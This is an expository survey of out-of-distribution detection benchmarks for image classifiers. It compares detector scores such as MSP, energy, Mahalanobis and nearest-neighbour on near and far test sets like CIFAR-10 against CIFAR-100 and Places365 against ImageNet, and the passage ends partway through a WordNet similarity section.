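# Out-of-distribution benchmarks built from semantically close classes

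## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is tested

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning classifier was trained to distinguish. For a classifier of dog breeds, a detector should flag any image that does not show one of the breeds in the training set. Researchers test a detector by mixing images of known classes with images of unknown ones and measuring how well it separates them. The result depends greatly on which unknown classes they choose, since handwritten digits are easy to tell from known dog breeds but a new breed is hard. Several groups have therefore built benchmarks from unknown classes that are close in meaning to the known ones, and the detectors that scored best on older, easier tests do not always score best on these.

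### The task

A neural network for image classification ends in one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the logit of class $i$ for the image $x$. The sum runs over the known classes only, so their probabilities always add up to one and the network cannot output "none of these". This does no harm if the test images come from the same distribution as the training images. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call this condition the closed-world assumption in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In their example, the assumption fails when users upload selfies to a food classifier, which labels each selfie as a dish unless it has a detector.

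A classifier can be confident even when its input belongs to none of its classes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the digit it picked was 91%. But a randomly chosen image of a real digit got higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time. A detector only needs to rank inputs, so the confidence was quite useful for detection even though it meant little as a probability.

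An in-distribution (ID) input belongs to one of the training classes and normally comes from the same image source as the training set. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to none of those classes. The detector gives each input a score $S(x)$ and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. Papers differ on whether a high score indicates ID or OOD. Here it indicates ID, so the detector flags $x$ as OOD when $S(x) < \lambda$. The operator usually sets $\lambda$ using only ID images, for instance so that 95% of them are classified as ID.

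Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work and supplied one. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability falls on image-label pairs that have almost no probability in the ID distribution. A photograph of a car is OOD for a dataset of animals because the pair "car image, car label" never occurs there. Under this definition, an unseen breed of terrier and a handwritten 7 are equally OOD for a dog classifier. Researchers use distance from the known classes only when designing tests, to distinguish near-OOD from far-OOD sets, and they do not agree on how to measure it.

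Test data can differ from training data in two ways. A semantic shift changes what the image shows. For example, a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, might receive a picture of an apple. A covariate shift changes how the image looks while its class stays the same. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a blurry photograph of a dog, which the classifier should still label as a dog. Most researchers in the field want a detector to flag semantic shifts but not covariate shifts.

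The two shifts are hard to separate in practice because, as Yang and colleagues point out, a change in the classes also changes the images. If the apples also come from another website, at another resolution, a detector that flags them may be reacting to the apples or to the resolution, and its success rate alone doesn't show which. Almost every benchmark of semantically close classes has this problem.

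### The basic scores

The most widely used detectors are post-hoc: they compute their score from a classifier as it stands, without retraining it. The oldest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i p_i(x)$$

MSP reacts to the lead of the top class over its rivals.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, divided the logits by a constant $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax, and tried values of $T$ up to 1000:

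$$S_T(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

For large $T$, $e^{f/T}$ is approximately $1 + f/T$. With $N$ classes and an average logit of $\bar f$, the score is then roughly $\frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{f_{\max} - \bar f}{T}\right)$. It depends on how far the top logit is above the average of all logits, whereas plain MSP depends mostly on how far it is above the few next-highest logits. The full method, ODIN, also shifts the pixels of each image slightly in the direction that raises the score. In one test, ODIN cut the share of foreign images wrongly accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%. However, $T$ and the size of the pixel shift were tuned on a sample of the same foreign images, which nobody has in deployment, though the ODIN paper reports that the choice of tuning set mattered little.

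A simpler idea is to skip the softmax and use the largest logit itself:

$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_i f_i(x)$$

MaxLogit measures the strength of the evidence for the best class, regardless of how the other classes score. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, argued for it because large classifiers have many classes that look alike. If a dog could be either of two breeds the classifier was trained on, the classifier splits its probability between them, and MSP drops even though the image is in-distribution. MaxLogit remains a standard baseline. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, call it the simplest and most powerful method and improve on it by adding some of the other large logits.

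The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, pools all the logits:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}, \qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x)$$

The energy score depends on the logits of all known classes, with the largest logit contributing most. Liu and colleagues show that at $T = 1$ the logarithm of MSP equals $E(x) + f_{\max}(x)$, the sum of the energy and the largest logit. Familiar images tend to have low energy and a high top logit, so the two terms partly cancel and MSP loses information that the energy keeps. In their example, MSP was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for an image from SVHN, a collection of house-number digits, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

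Some invented logits make the differences easier to see. Suppose a classifier knows three classes: husky, malamute and teapot.

| Image | Logits | MSP | Top logit minus average | MaxLogit | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear husky (ID) | 12, 4, 2 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Husky that could be a malamute (ID) | 12, 12, 0 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 12.7 |
| Bridge (OOD) | 9, 1, −1 | 1.00 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
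| Samoyed, another dog breed (OOD) | 11.5, 11.5, 0 | 0.50 | 3.8 | 11.5 | 12.2 |

The bridge's logits are the clear husky's minus 3, and adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output at any temperature. MSP therefore ranks the bridge level with the clear husky and above the ambiguous one, while MaxLogit and energy rank it last. MSP ranks the Samoyed far below the clear husky, but energy ranks it above, because two known breeds each contribute a large logit. Real classifiers may not behave this way, but these examples show that one score could outperform another on distant classes and do worse on close ones.

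Two further scores ignore the logits and work on the features, the long list of numbers $h(x)$ that the network computes in its second-to-last layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each training class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes together. Their score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

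$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \; -\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix rescales each direction by how much the training features vary along it, so a small step in a direction where they hardly vary counts as a large distance. The score measures the distance to the nearest class centre in those units. Much of its early success came from two additions, a small change to the input as in ODIN and the use of earlier layers. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, the plain score detected 54.5% of SVHN digits, and the version with both additions detected 96.4%. Early layers generally respond more to colour and texture than to objects, so part of the gain may come from how the digits look.

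The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption statistically and rejected it. Their alternative scales every feature vector to length one, $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, and measures the distance from the test image to its $k$-th nearest training image:

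$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

"Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors" scores a test image by the distance from its features to those of its $k$-th nearest training image, with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. This distance is larger when there are fewer training images near the test image, and the method makes no assumption about the shape of the classes in feature space. Other detectors, such as relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, also compute their scores from features, logits or both.

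### Measuring a detector

The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more likely to be OOD than a random ID input. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%.

Suppose a detector gives three ID images the confidences 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three far-OOD images 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The ID image has the higher confidence in all nine pairs of one ID and one OOD image, so the AUROC is 9/9, or 100%. Suppose three near-OOD images with confidences 0.85, 0.7 and 0.5 then replace the far-OOD images. The ID image at 0.9 has a higher confidence than all three, the one at 0.8 than two, and the one at 0.6 than one, so the AUROC drops to 6/9, or 67%. The detector, the classifier and the ID images are the same in both tests, so a published AUROC depends on the choice of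 OOD classes as well as on the detector.

The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a user has to pick one. The FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector correctly identifies 95% of the positives, and lower is better. Papers differ on which class is positive. Liang et al., Lee et al., Liu et al. and Sun et al. choose ID, so they set the threshold to accept 95% of ID images and report the share of OOD images that are also accepted. Zhang et al. choose OOD, so they report the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images.

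The choice of positive class does not affect the AUROC, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, because it only reverses every comparison. It can change the FPR@95 a lot. The near-OOD example has so few images that catching 95% of the positives means catching all three, and the FPR@95 is 2/3 under either convention. If the highest near-OOD confidence were 0.95 instead of 0.85, the rate with ID as positive would stay at 2/3, because the threshold would still be 0.6 and two OOD images would still pass. With OOD as positive, the detector would have to flag every image with confidence up to 0.95, including all three ID images, and the rate would rise to 100%.

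The two measures can also rank detectors differently. When Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on SVHN, energy had a much better FPR@95 than MSP (35.59% against 48.49%) but a slightly worse AUROC (90.96% against 91.89%). To show that a new benchmark reverses the order of detectors, a study therefore has to use the same metric on the old and new benchmarks.

### Where the images come from

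Most of the semantically close benchmarks draw on ImageNet. Its classes follow WordNet, a lexical database that groups synonymous words into "synsets" and arranges these from general to specific, for example from animal to vertebrate, bird, aquatic bird and swan. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the full collection, usually called ImageNet-21K, has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 synsets. ImageNet-1K, the standard training set for classifiers, is a selection of 1,000 of these classes in which none is an ancestor of another. The selection is uneven, with 118 dog breeds according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

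The roughly 20,000 remaining classes could supply foreign images at every distance, as measured in WordNet, but their labels are not always reliable. Each image carries a single label, which may not be the most specific one that applies. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (Ridnik, Noy and colleagues, 2021) shows two pictures of cows, one labeled "cow" and the other "animal". Using "furniture" as a foreign class may therefore bring in chairs of a kind the classifier was trained on. Such contamination, the presence of ID objects in an OOD test set, makes a good detector look bad because it correctly scores the chairs as familiar.

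Places365 is a scene recognition dataset whose labels name the setting, such as a kitchen or a beach, rather than the objects in it. Researchers often use it as the out-of-distribution set when testing object classifiers, although a kitchen image may contain objects from the classes the classifier was trained on.

### Comparing two orders

To check whether two tests rank detectors alike, researchers use the Spearman correlation. Rank the $n$ detectors on each test, let $d$ be the difference between a detector's two ranks, and compute (if there are no ties)

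$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. As a real example, Sun and colleagues report results for three detectors on the same CIFAR-10 classifier. The entries are AUROC in percent, with each detector's rank among the three in brackets. Textures is a set of close-up surface patterns.

| Detector | SVHN | Textures | Places365 |
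|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 97.80 (1) | 92.91 (2) | 69.56 (3) |
| $k$-th nearest neighbour | 95.48 (2) | 94.96 (1) | 89.93 (2) |
| Energy | 91.22 (3) | 89.37 (3) | 91.02 (1) |

Between SVHN and Textures, two detectors with adjacent ranks swap positions, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and $\rho$ is 0.5. Between SVHN and Places365, the ranking reverses completely, so the sum is 8 and $\rho$ is −1. Three detectors can be ranked in only six ways, so an exact reversal would occur by chance one time in six. The coefficient also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Mahalanobis's 28-point loss on Places365 counts the same as a much smaller loss that also moved it down two places.

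House numbers, surface patterns and scenes are all far in meaning from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, but the order still reversed. A reversal on a near-OOD benchmark is therefore not by itself evidence that closeness in meaning caused it.

Semantically close classes can narrow the gap between two detectors without changing which one ranks higher. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier on Places365 and tested it on several datasets, including computer-generated blobs and Places69, a set of scene categories missing from Places365. On the blobs, MaxLogit had an AUROC of 98%, compared with 72% for MSP. On Places69, MaxLogit had 64% and MSP had 61%. Both detectors did far worse on Places69 than on their best datasets.

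Researchers knew from the start that detection is harder when foreign data resemble the known data. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger on newspaper text and got an AUROC of 80% with tweets as the foreign set but only 61% with blog posts, which read more like newspapers. Liang and colleagues found the same tendency for image collections, using a statistical distance between the images themselves. Both results concern closeness in style or appearance. Closeness in meaning is a different variable, and testing it requires foreign classes chosen by what they show. Such classes can be used to test whether all detectors' scores fall together as the foreign classes move closer to the known ones, or whether the detectors' ranking changes.

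## CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and the first near and far tests

In the earliest tests, researchers trained a classifier on one dataset, called that dataset ID, and treated one or more other datasets as entirely OOD, without choosing particular classes from them. Hendrycks and Gimpel did this in 2016. Liang and colleagues added test sets that many later papers reused, including Tiny-ImageNet (a low-resolution sample of 200 ImageNet classes) and LSUN (a collection of scenes). In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) tested a new detector using Tiny-ImageNet, LSUN, another scene collection called iSUN, and two kinds of random noise as OOD inputs.

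Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, counted how many of 63 papers from 2015 to 2021 used each dataset. CIFAR-10 appeared in 87% of them, CIFAR-100 and SVHN in 57% each, and the handwritten digits of MNIST in 56%. Places365, which has larger and more varied photographs, appeared in 17%, and only one paper trained on it. Recalcati and colleagues attribute this pattern to convenience, because the popular datasets are easy to obtain and process, and using the same ones as other papers makes comparison simple. Most of the evidence on which detector was best therefore came from a few collections of very small images.

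### The case against whole datasets

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argued that these tests reward the wrong ability. Two separately collected datasets differ in how their makers gathered and processed the images (a covariate shift) as well as in what the images show (a semantic shift), so a detector can score well by picking up quirks of collection and processing. They suspected that much of the field's progress might consist of detectors getting better at this.

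They backed the suspicion with a deliberately crude detector. It fits a mixture of three bell curves to the pixel colours of CIFAR-10 and flags images whose colours are improbable under the fit, so it has no access to shapes or objects. They scored it by average precision:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_k P_k\,(R_k - R_{k-1})$$

At threshold $k$, the precision $P_k$ is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and the recall $R_k$ is the share of OOD images that the detector flags. A random detector gets an average precision equal to the share of OOD images in the test. Ahmed and Courville preferred average precision because anomalies are rare in practice and the AUROC does not reflect how rare they are.

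The colour detector scored 99.03% on resized Tiny-ImageNet, 99.77% on resized LSUN and 99.21% on iSUN. It scored only 58.06% on a version of LSUN made of cropped patches, many of them nearly uniform in colour. On those patches, a simple measure of how many edges an image contains scored about 87.5%.

Their replacement test takes the known and unknown classes from the same dataset. They hold out one of CIFAR-10's ten classes, train on the other nine, and test whether the detector flags the missing class. They repeat this for each class and average the results. On this test the colour detector fell to 11.17%, where guessing would give 10%. Ahmed and Courville ran the same procedure on STL-10, a similar ten-class set with larger images, and on five families of sibling classes from ImageNet. The table gives average precision in percent.

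| Held-out classes from | Guessing | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.00 | 34.92 | 36.63 |
| STL-10 | 10.00 | 21.07 | 22.27 |
| Hounds (12 classes) | 8.33 | 23.92 | 25.85 |
| Cars (10) | 10.00 | 21.54 | 22.49 |
| Colubrid snakes (9) | 11.11 | 18.62 | 19.18 |
| Spiders (6) | 16.67 | 21.20 | 24.15 |
| Fungi (6) | 16.67 | 42.56 | 44.59 |

Both detectors did poorly, and ODIN kept a small lead throughout, so the harder classes did not change the ranking of these two. A fungus held out of training was far easier to detect than a held-out spider, although both families have the same number of classes and both consist of sibling classes. Within CIFAR-10, MSP scored 49.11% when deer were held out and 14.13% when automobiles were, presumably because the classifier was still trained on trucks and classified the automobiles as trucks.

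Held-out classes can still have visual giveaways. Ahmed and Courville observed that photos of ringneck snakes usually show them in a human hand and photos of race cars usually show them on a track, so a detector could react to the hand or the track. This is one reason they asked for many hold-out trials instead of one fixed split, which might happen to favour a detector that exploits such backgrounds. Recalcati and colleagues point out that hold-out tests also change the training set, so researchers cannot use them on an existing classifier.

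### A first number for closeness

Testing CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was a compromise that took less work. Both datasets come from Alex Krizhevsky's 2009 work and consist of 32 by 32 pixel colour images, and they share no classes. A detector therefore cannot use image size to tell them apart, and researchers can train on either dataset without altering it.

Winkens and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, called tests like this near-OOD and tests like CIFAR against SVHN far-OOD. They also proposed a way to measure the difference, the confusion log probability (CLP). First, train several classifiers on the ID and OOD classes together, so that each can in principle tell all of them apart. Then show them foreign test images and record how much probability they still put on the ID classes. In the notation of *Understanding the properties and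 limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022), which uses the measure class by class, the average over $N$ classifiers for a foreign image $x$ and an ID class $k$ is

$$c_k(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p^j(\hat y = k \mid x)$$

and the CLP of class $k$ for a foreign test set $D$ is

$$\text{CLP}_k(D) = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} c_k(x)\right)$$

Summing $c_k(x)$ over all ID classes before taking the logarithm gives one number for the whole pair of datasets. The value is never above zero, and values nearer zero mean more confusion. If the classifiers put an average of 5% of their probability on ID classes when they see foreign images, the CLP is $\log 0.05$, or about −3.0. If they put 0.01% there, it is about −9.2. (Both percentages are invented.)

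Anyone can recompute the CLP, which gives it a clear advantage over calling two datasets "similar" by eye. But it measures how easily a network confuses the images, and similar meaning is only one cause of confusion. If the foreign set contained the same dog breeds as the ID set under different labels, but at a visibly different sharpness, the classifiers could learn to separate the two sets by sharpness, and the CLP would then put them far apart. The CLP is also slightly circular as an explanation of difficulty, because it predicts how hard the images are for one network from how hard the same images are for another.

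Some classes in a near-OOD pair are semantically far apart. CIFAR-100 contains flowers, fruits, fish and household devices as well as mammals and vehicles. CIFAR-10's automobile class is absent from CIFAR-100 and close to only a few of its classes, so the label "near-OOD" covers very different semantic distances.

### What pretraining did to the near test

By 2021, detectors had almost solved the far test but not the near test. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) put the best earlier AUROC for a CIFAR-100 classifier at close to 99% with SVHN as the out-of-distribution set and about 85% with CIFAR-10. They raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 96% by applying the existing MSP and Mahalanobis scores to a Vision Transformer (ViT), a network that splits an image into patches and learns how the patches relate. The ViT was already trained on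 ImageNet-21K, and they fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100.

The table gives AUROC in percent for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. BiT is a large convolutional network, and MLP-Mixer is built from fully connected layers.

| Pretrained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, smaller | 87.01 | 81.15 | 81.71 |
| BiT, larger | 91.55 | 83.69 | 90.10 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.40 | 90.22 | 95.31 |
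| ViT | 90.95 | 91.89 | 95.53 |
| ViT with convolutional first stage | 91.71 | 92.08 | 96.23 |
| ViT, training stopped early | 88.71 | 88.82 | 93.05 |
| ViT pretrained without labels (DINO) | 88.95 | 81.25 | 88.78 |

Fort and colleagues sorted CIFAR images by hand and estimated human performance at 96%, though they don't claim that people can do no better. With the same classes, changing the network moved the Mahalanobis score by more than 14 points. Swapping the datasets so that CIFAR-10 was the ID set raised the smaller BiT network's score from 81.71% to 95.52%. The two sets of classes are equally close in meaning in either direction, so semantic distance alone cannot explain the difficulty.

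There is an obvious objection to the 96%. The classes of ImageNet-21K include many kinds of dog, cat, ship and truck. The network had therefore probably seen thousands of labelled examples of the "unknown" CIFAR-10 classes before anyone tested it, and they were foreign only to its last round of training. The literature has taken the worry up: *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) cites a paper entitled *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*

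A direct test of the objection would be to pretrain the same network on ImageNet-21K with the CIFAR-10 classes removed. The comparisons by Fort and colleagues provide only indirect, mixed evidence. The smaller BiT network was also pretrained on ImageNet-21K and still fell short of the earlier 85%, so exposure to the classes is not enough. Labels in pretraining do help, since the DINO network, which learned from images alone, scored about four points below a ViT of similar accuracy when both used the Mahalanobis score. DINO still beat 85%, which makes it less likely that labels explain the whole improvement, but a network can also become familiar with cats from unlabelled images.

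Fort and colleagues tested how well CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images. Given only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes, CLIP detected the CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 69.49%. When the researchers also supplied the names of the CIFAR-10 classes, the AUROC rose to 94.68%. CLIP's training data surely included cats and trucks, but this helped detection little without the CIFAR-10 class names. Fine-tuned networks may behave differently.

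The best evidence that pretraining can help without exposure to the test classes comes from an experiment by Fort and colleagues on classifying bacteria from 250-letter DNA sequences. The known classes were ten that biologists discovered before 2011, and the out-of-distribution test classes were sixty discovered after 2016. The model was pretrained to predict hidden letters in sequences from the known classes and from a separate group discovered between those periods, so it never saw the test classes. Compared with an older convolutional network, the pretrained transformer raised AUROC from 64.75% to 77.49% for Mahalanobis and from 65.84% to 73.53% for MSP, though some of that gain may come from the change in architecture.

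The bacteria data also allow a measure of distance that doesn't depend on the classifier. For each out-of-distribution class, Fort and colleagues computed the genetic distance to the nearest known class and compared it with the detection score. With the older network, distance explained none of the variation in the Mahalanobis results ($r^2 = 0.0000$) and about 12% in the MSP results. The relation was clearer after pretraining. Real-world similarity between classes seems to make detection hard only to the extent that the network's features reflect it.

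### Known classes inside the foreign sets

Whole-dataset tests were also contaminated. Ahmed and Courville had noted in passing that Tiny-ImageNet contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, as does CIFAR-10. In *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced the SC-OOD benchmark to address this.

"Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection" relabelled images in the out-of-distribution test datasets as in-distribution (ID) if they showed a class the classifier knew. The first pass moved whole classes, so the golden retrievers and Chihuahuas of Tiny-ImageNet became ID images for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The second pass moved single images that show a known object under an unrelated label, such as a dog sitting in a bucket. For CIFAR-10, the two passes relabelled 1,207 of 10,000 images from Tiny-ImageNet, 1,305 of 36,500 from Places365 and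 2 of 10,000 from LSUN. For CIFAR-100, which has many more everyday objects, the LSUN count was 2,429. The relabelled images stayed in the test, so a detector has to accept a dog from another dataset as well as reject new classes. Two later benchmarks, NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, deal with the same contamination at ImageNet scale.

Scores were much worse on the new benchmark. For MCD, a detector that trains two classifier heads to disagree on extra foreign images, the FPR@95 with ID as the positive class rose from 0.01% to 68.6%. The relabelling may not explain the whole increase, because the source images and the method of shrinking them also changed. The old test used Tiny-ImageNet's test images and shrank them by nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies single pixels and leaves a grainy picture. SC-OOD uses the validation images, whose labels are public, and shrinks them by bilinear interpolation,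 which blends neighbouring pixels and gives a smooth picture like those in CIFAR-10.

Yang and colleagues made the changes one at a time, each on top of the last, and recorded the FPR@95 in percent. UDG is their own detector.

| Detector | Old test | Validation images | Smooth resizing | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 0.01 | 59.1 | 61.5 | 68.6 |
| ODIN | 0.46 | 14.3 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Energy | 1.56 | 22.8 | 45.6 | 50.6 |
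| UDG | 12.3 | 18.3 | 43.7 | 48.3 |

The ranking of the four detectors reverses from the first column to the last, a Spearman correlation of −1. But the reversal is already complete in the third column, before Yang and colleagues had relabelled anything. Relabelling added 4.6 to 7.1 points to the error rates and changed the AUROC by at most half a point, but it did not change the ranking. Resizing raised the error rate more than any other step for both ODIN (35.6 of 54.5 points) and energy (22.8 of 49.0), which supports the paper's diagnosis that detectors had been reacting to graininess. But the switch to validation images raised energy's error rate almost as much, by 21.2 points. MCD lost nearly everything when the test merely switched to different images from the same dataset, possibly because it overfits the foreign images it trains on, as Yang and colleagues found elsewhere. UDG's rise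 also calls for some caution, because its extra training images came from Tiny-ImageNet.

This comparison covers one pair of datasets, but it is a rare one that separates the causes, and a cause other than semantic closeness changed the order.

The ranking of energy and MSP also depends on the metric, as it did on SVHN. In the main SC-OOD results for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, where there was nothing to relabel, energy had a better FPR@95 than MSP (56.98% against 61.19%) but a much worse AUROC (79.65% against 87.40%).

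### Detectors that change places

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested whether any detector consistently performs best when all use the same training. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and paired each training dataset with seven test datasets. They excluded the three pairs that matched a dataset with itself and two with heavy overlap, such as CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which share nine of their ten classes. This left 16 pairs. They kept Tiny-ImageNet because earlier papers had used it, despite the overlap that SC-OOD documents.

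No detector saw foreign images in advance. By AUROC, Mahalanobis beat MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs and ODIN on 12, and ODIN beat MSP on 14. The paper's title slightly overstates the inconsistency in these results, since a detector that wins at least three quarters of its comparisons is a reasonable default. Tajwar and colleagues found better evidence of inconsistency when they cut the training data to a tenth. Mahalanobis then beat MSP on only 7 pairs and ODIN on only 3. The researchers attribute the fall to the covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate. The foreign classes were the same in both rounds, so again something other than the meaning of the classes changed the detectors' ranking. OpenOOD v1.5 has since run a much larger set of detectors on the CIFAR pairs.

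Two artificial datasets in the paper suggest how distance could change the ranking of detectors. Each has two known classes of points on a plane, separated by a straight line. In the first dataset, the foreign points are far from both the line and every known point. MSP's confidence rises with distance from the line, so it gives every foreign point a higher confidence than every known one and gets an AUROC of 0%. A detector that measures distance to the nearest training point gets 100%. In the second dataset, the foreign points are close to the line, with a few stray known points beside them. MSP's confidence is low near the line, so it gets 100%, while the distance detector gets 32.5% because the stray points are so close to the foreign ones.

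If far classes usually resemble the first picture and near classes the second, distance-based scores should do better on far tests and MSP on near ones. Tajwar and colleagues cite such a result from Ren and colleagues (2021), who found that MSP beat Mahalanobis on similar distributions such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But on the same two datasets, Mahalanobis beat MSP in every pretrained network that Fort and colleagues tried. In the bacteria test, MSP was slightly ahead in the older network, but Mahalanobis was ahead by four points after pretraining. Both pictures depend on where the foreign points fall among the network's features, and pretraining can move those points without changing how close the classes are in meaning.

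## Places365 against ImageNet, with each class judged by its meaning

A scene classifier trained on Places365 labels an ImageNet photograph of an alp as "mountain" and one of a mountain tent as "campsite". Under the usual whole-dataset rule, both photographs are OOD because they come from ImageNet, so a detector that accepts them makes two errors. Recalcati and colleagues argue that a user would find both labels acceptable. In their view, benchmark designers must judge whether each class is OOD by what its images show, rather than by source dataset alone.

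The benchmark came out of FACETS, a research project on profile pictures from social networks, and it simulates a ready-made scene classifier tagging such pictures. It therefore uses Places365 as the ID dataset, although most researchers use ImageNet as ID and Places365 as OOD, and it tests only detectors that leave the classifier unchanged.

The researchers built seven test sets, each with 18,250 Places365 images as ID. In the baseline set, the OOD images are house numbers from SVHN. In the inter-dataset set, they come from ImageNet-1K. Three more sets use WordNet to sort the ImageNet classes into ID and OOD, and the last two use labels the researchers assigned by hand.

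### Removing only the classes with matching names

The inter-dataset set copies an earlier design. Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, trained one classifier on 500 ImageNet classes and another on 217 classes of Places-434, an extended version of Places365. They tested each classifier on random noise, images from the other dataset, and the classes left out of its own dataset. Before the cross-dataset test, they removed 18 classes that appear in both datasets. Recalcati and colleagues object that this step relied on exact name matches, which underestimate how much the two datasets overlap in meaning.

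Even matching classes by name can miss shared classes. Recalcati and colleagues removed 32 shared classes for their own inter-dataset set, although Places365 is the smaller collection. They also graphed which classes their classifier assigned to which images, and deleted the links between classes with identical names. Strong links remained between "shoe_shop" and "shoe shop" and between "carrousel" and "carousel". If they used the same matching rule to pick the 32 classes, some pictures of shoe shops count as OOD for a classifier trained on shoe shops.

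Roady and colleagues' results are useful because they tested both directions. The table gives AUROC in percent for classifiers with ordinary training. The one-class SVM fits a single boundary around the features of all the training images. OpenMax adjusts the logits according to how far an image lies from the class averages and adds a "none of these" output.

| Detector | ImageNet as ID, Places as OOD | ImageNet as ID, held-out ImageNet classes as OOD | Places as ID, ImageNet as OOD | Places as ID, held-out Places classes as OOD |
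|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 90.6 | 85.2 | 49.9 | 47.4 |
| One-class SVM | 82.8 | 69.6 | 62.4 | 61.7 |
| MSP | 82.3 | 78.5 | 60.4 | 58.9 |
| OpenMax | 79.2 | 74.1 | 79.7 | 62.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 59.2 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 71.4 |

ODIN was the best of the five detectors when ImageNet was the in-distribution dataset and no better than guessing when Places was. The Spearman correlation between the five detectors' results in the two tests is −0.8. The semantic distance between objects and scenes is the same in both tests, so it can't explain the change. Roady and colleagues connect the change with classifier accuracy, which was 78% for ImageNet and 55% for Places. Scores computed from a network's outputs seem to work less well when the network is often wrong.

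Replacing the other dataset with held-out classes from the in-distribution (ID) dataset brings the foreign classes closer in meaning, and it changed the detectors' ranking much less. The correlation between the two tests is 0.7 with ImageNet as ID and 0.9 with Places as ID. The one-class SVM lost the most with ImageNet as ID, about 13 points. OODL, the detector whose drop in performance Recalcati and colleagues emphasise, uses the same kind of boundary.

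### Scoring closeness with WordNet

An ImageNet class and a Places365 class both need a place in WordNet before their meanings can be compared. ImageNet's labels are already WordNet synsets, but Places365 uses ordinary words, which can have several senses. For example, "bar" can mean a place that serves drinks or a metal rod. Recalcati and colleagues did most of the mapping automatically and placed by hand the scene labels that fitted no synset neatly.

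They then averaged three similarity measures. All three use only WordNet's "is a kind of" links. Let $p$ be the number of synsets on the shortest path between synsets $a$ and $b$, counting both ends. The simplest measure is its inverse:

$$\text{Path}(a,b) = \frac{1}{p}$$

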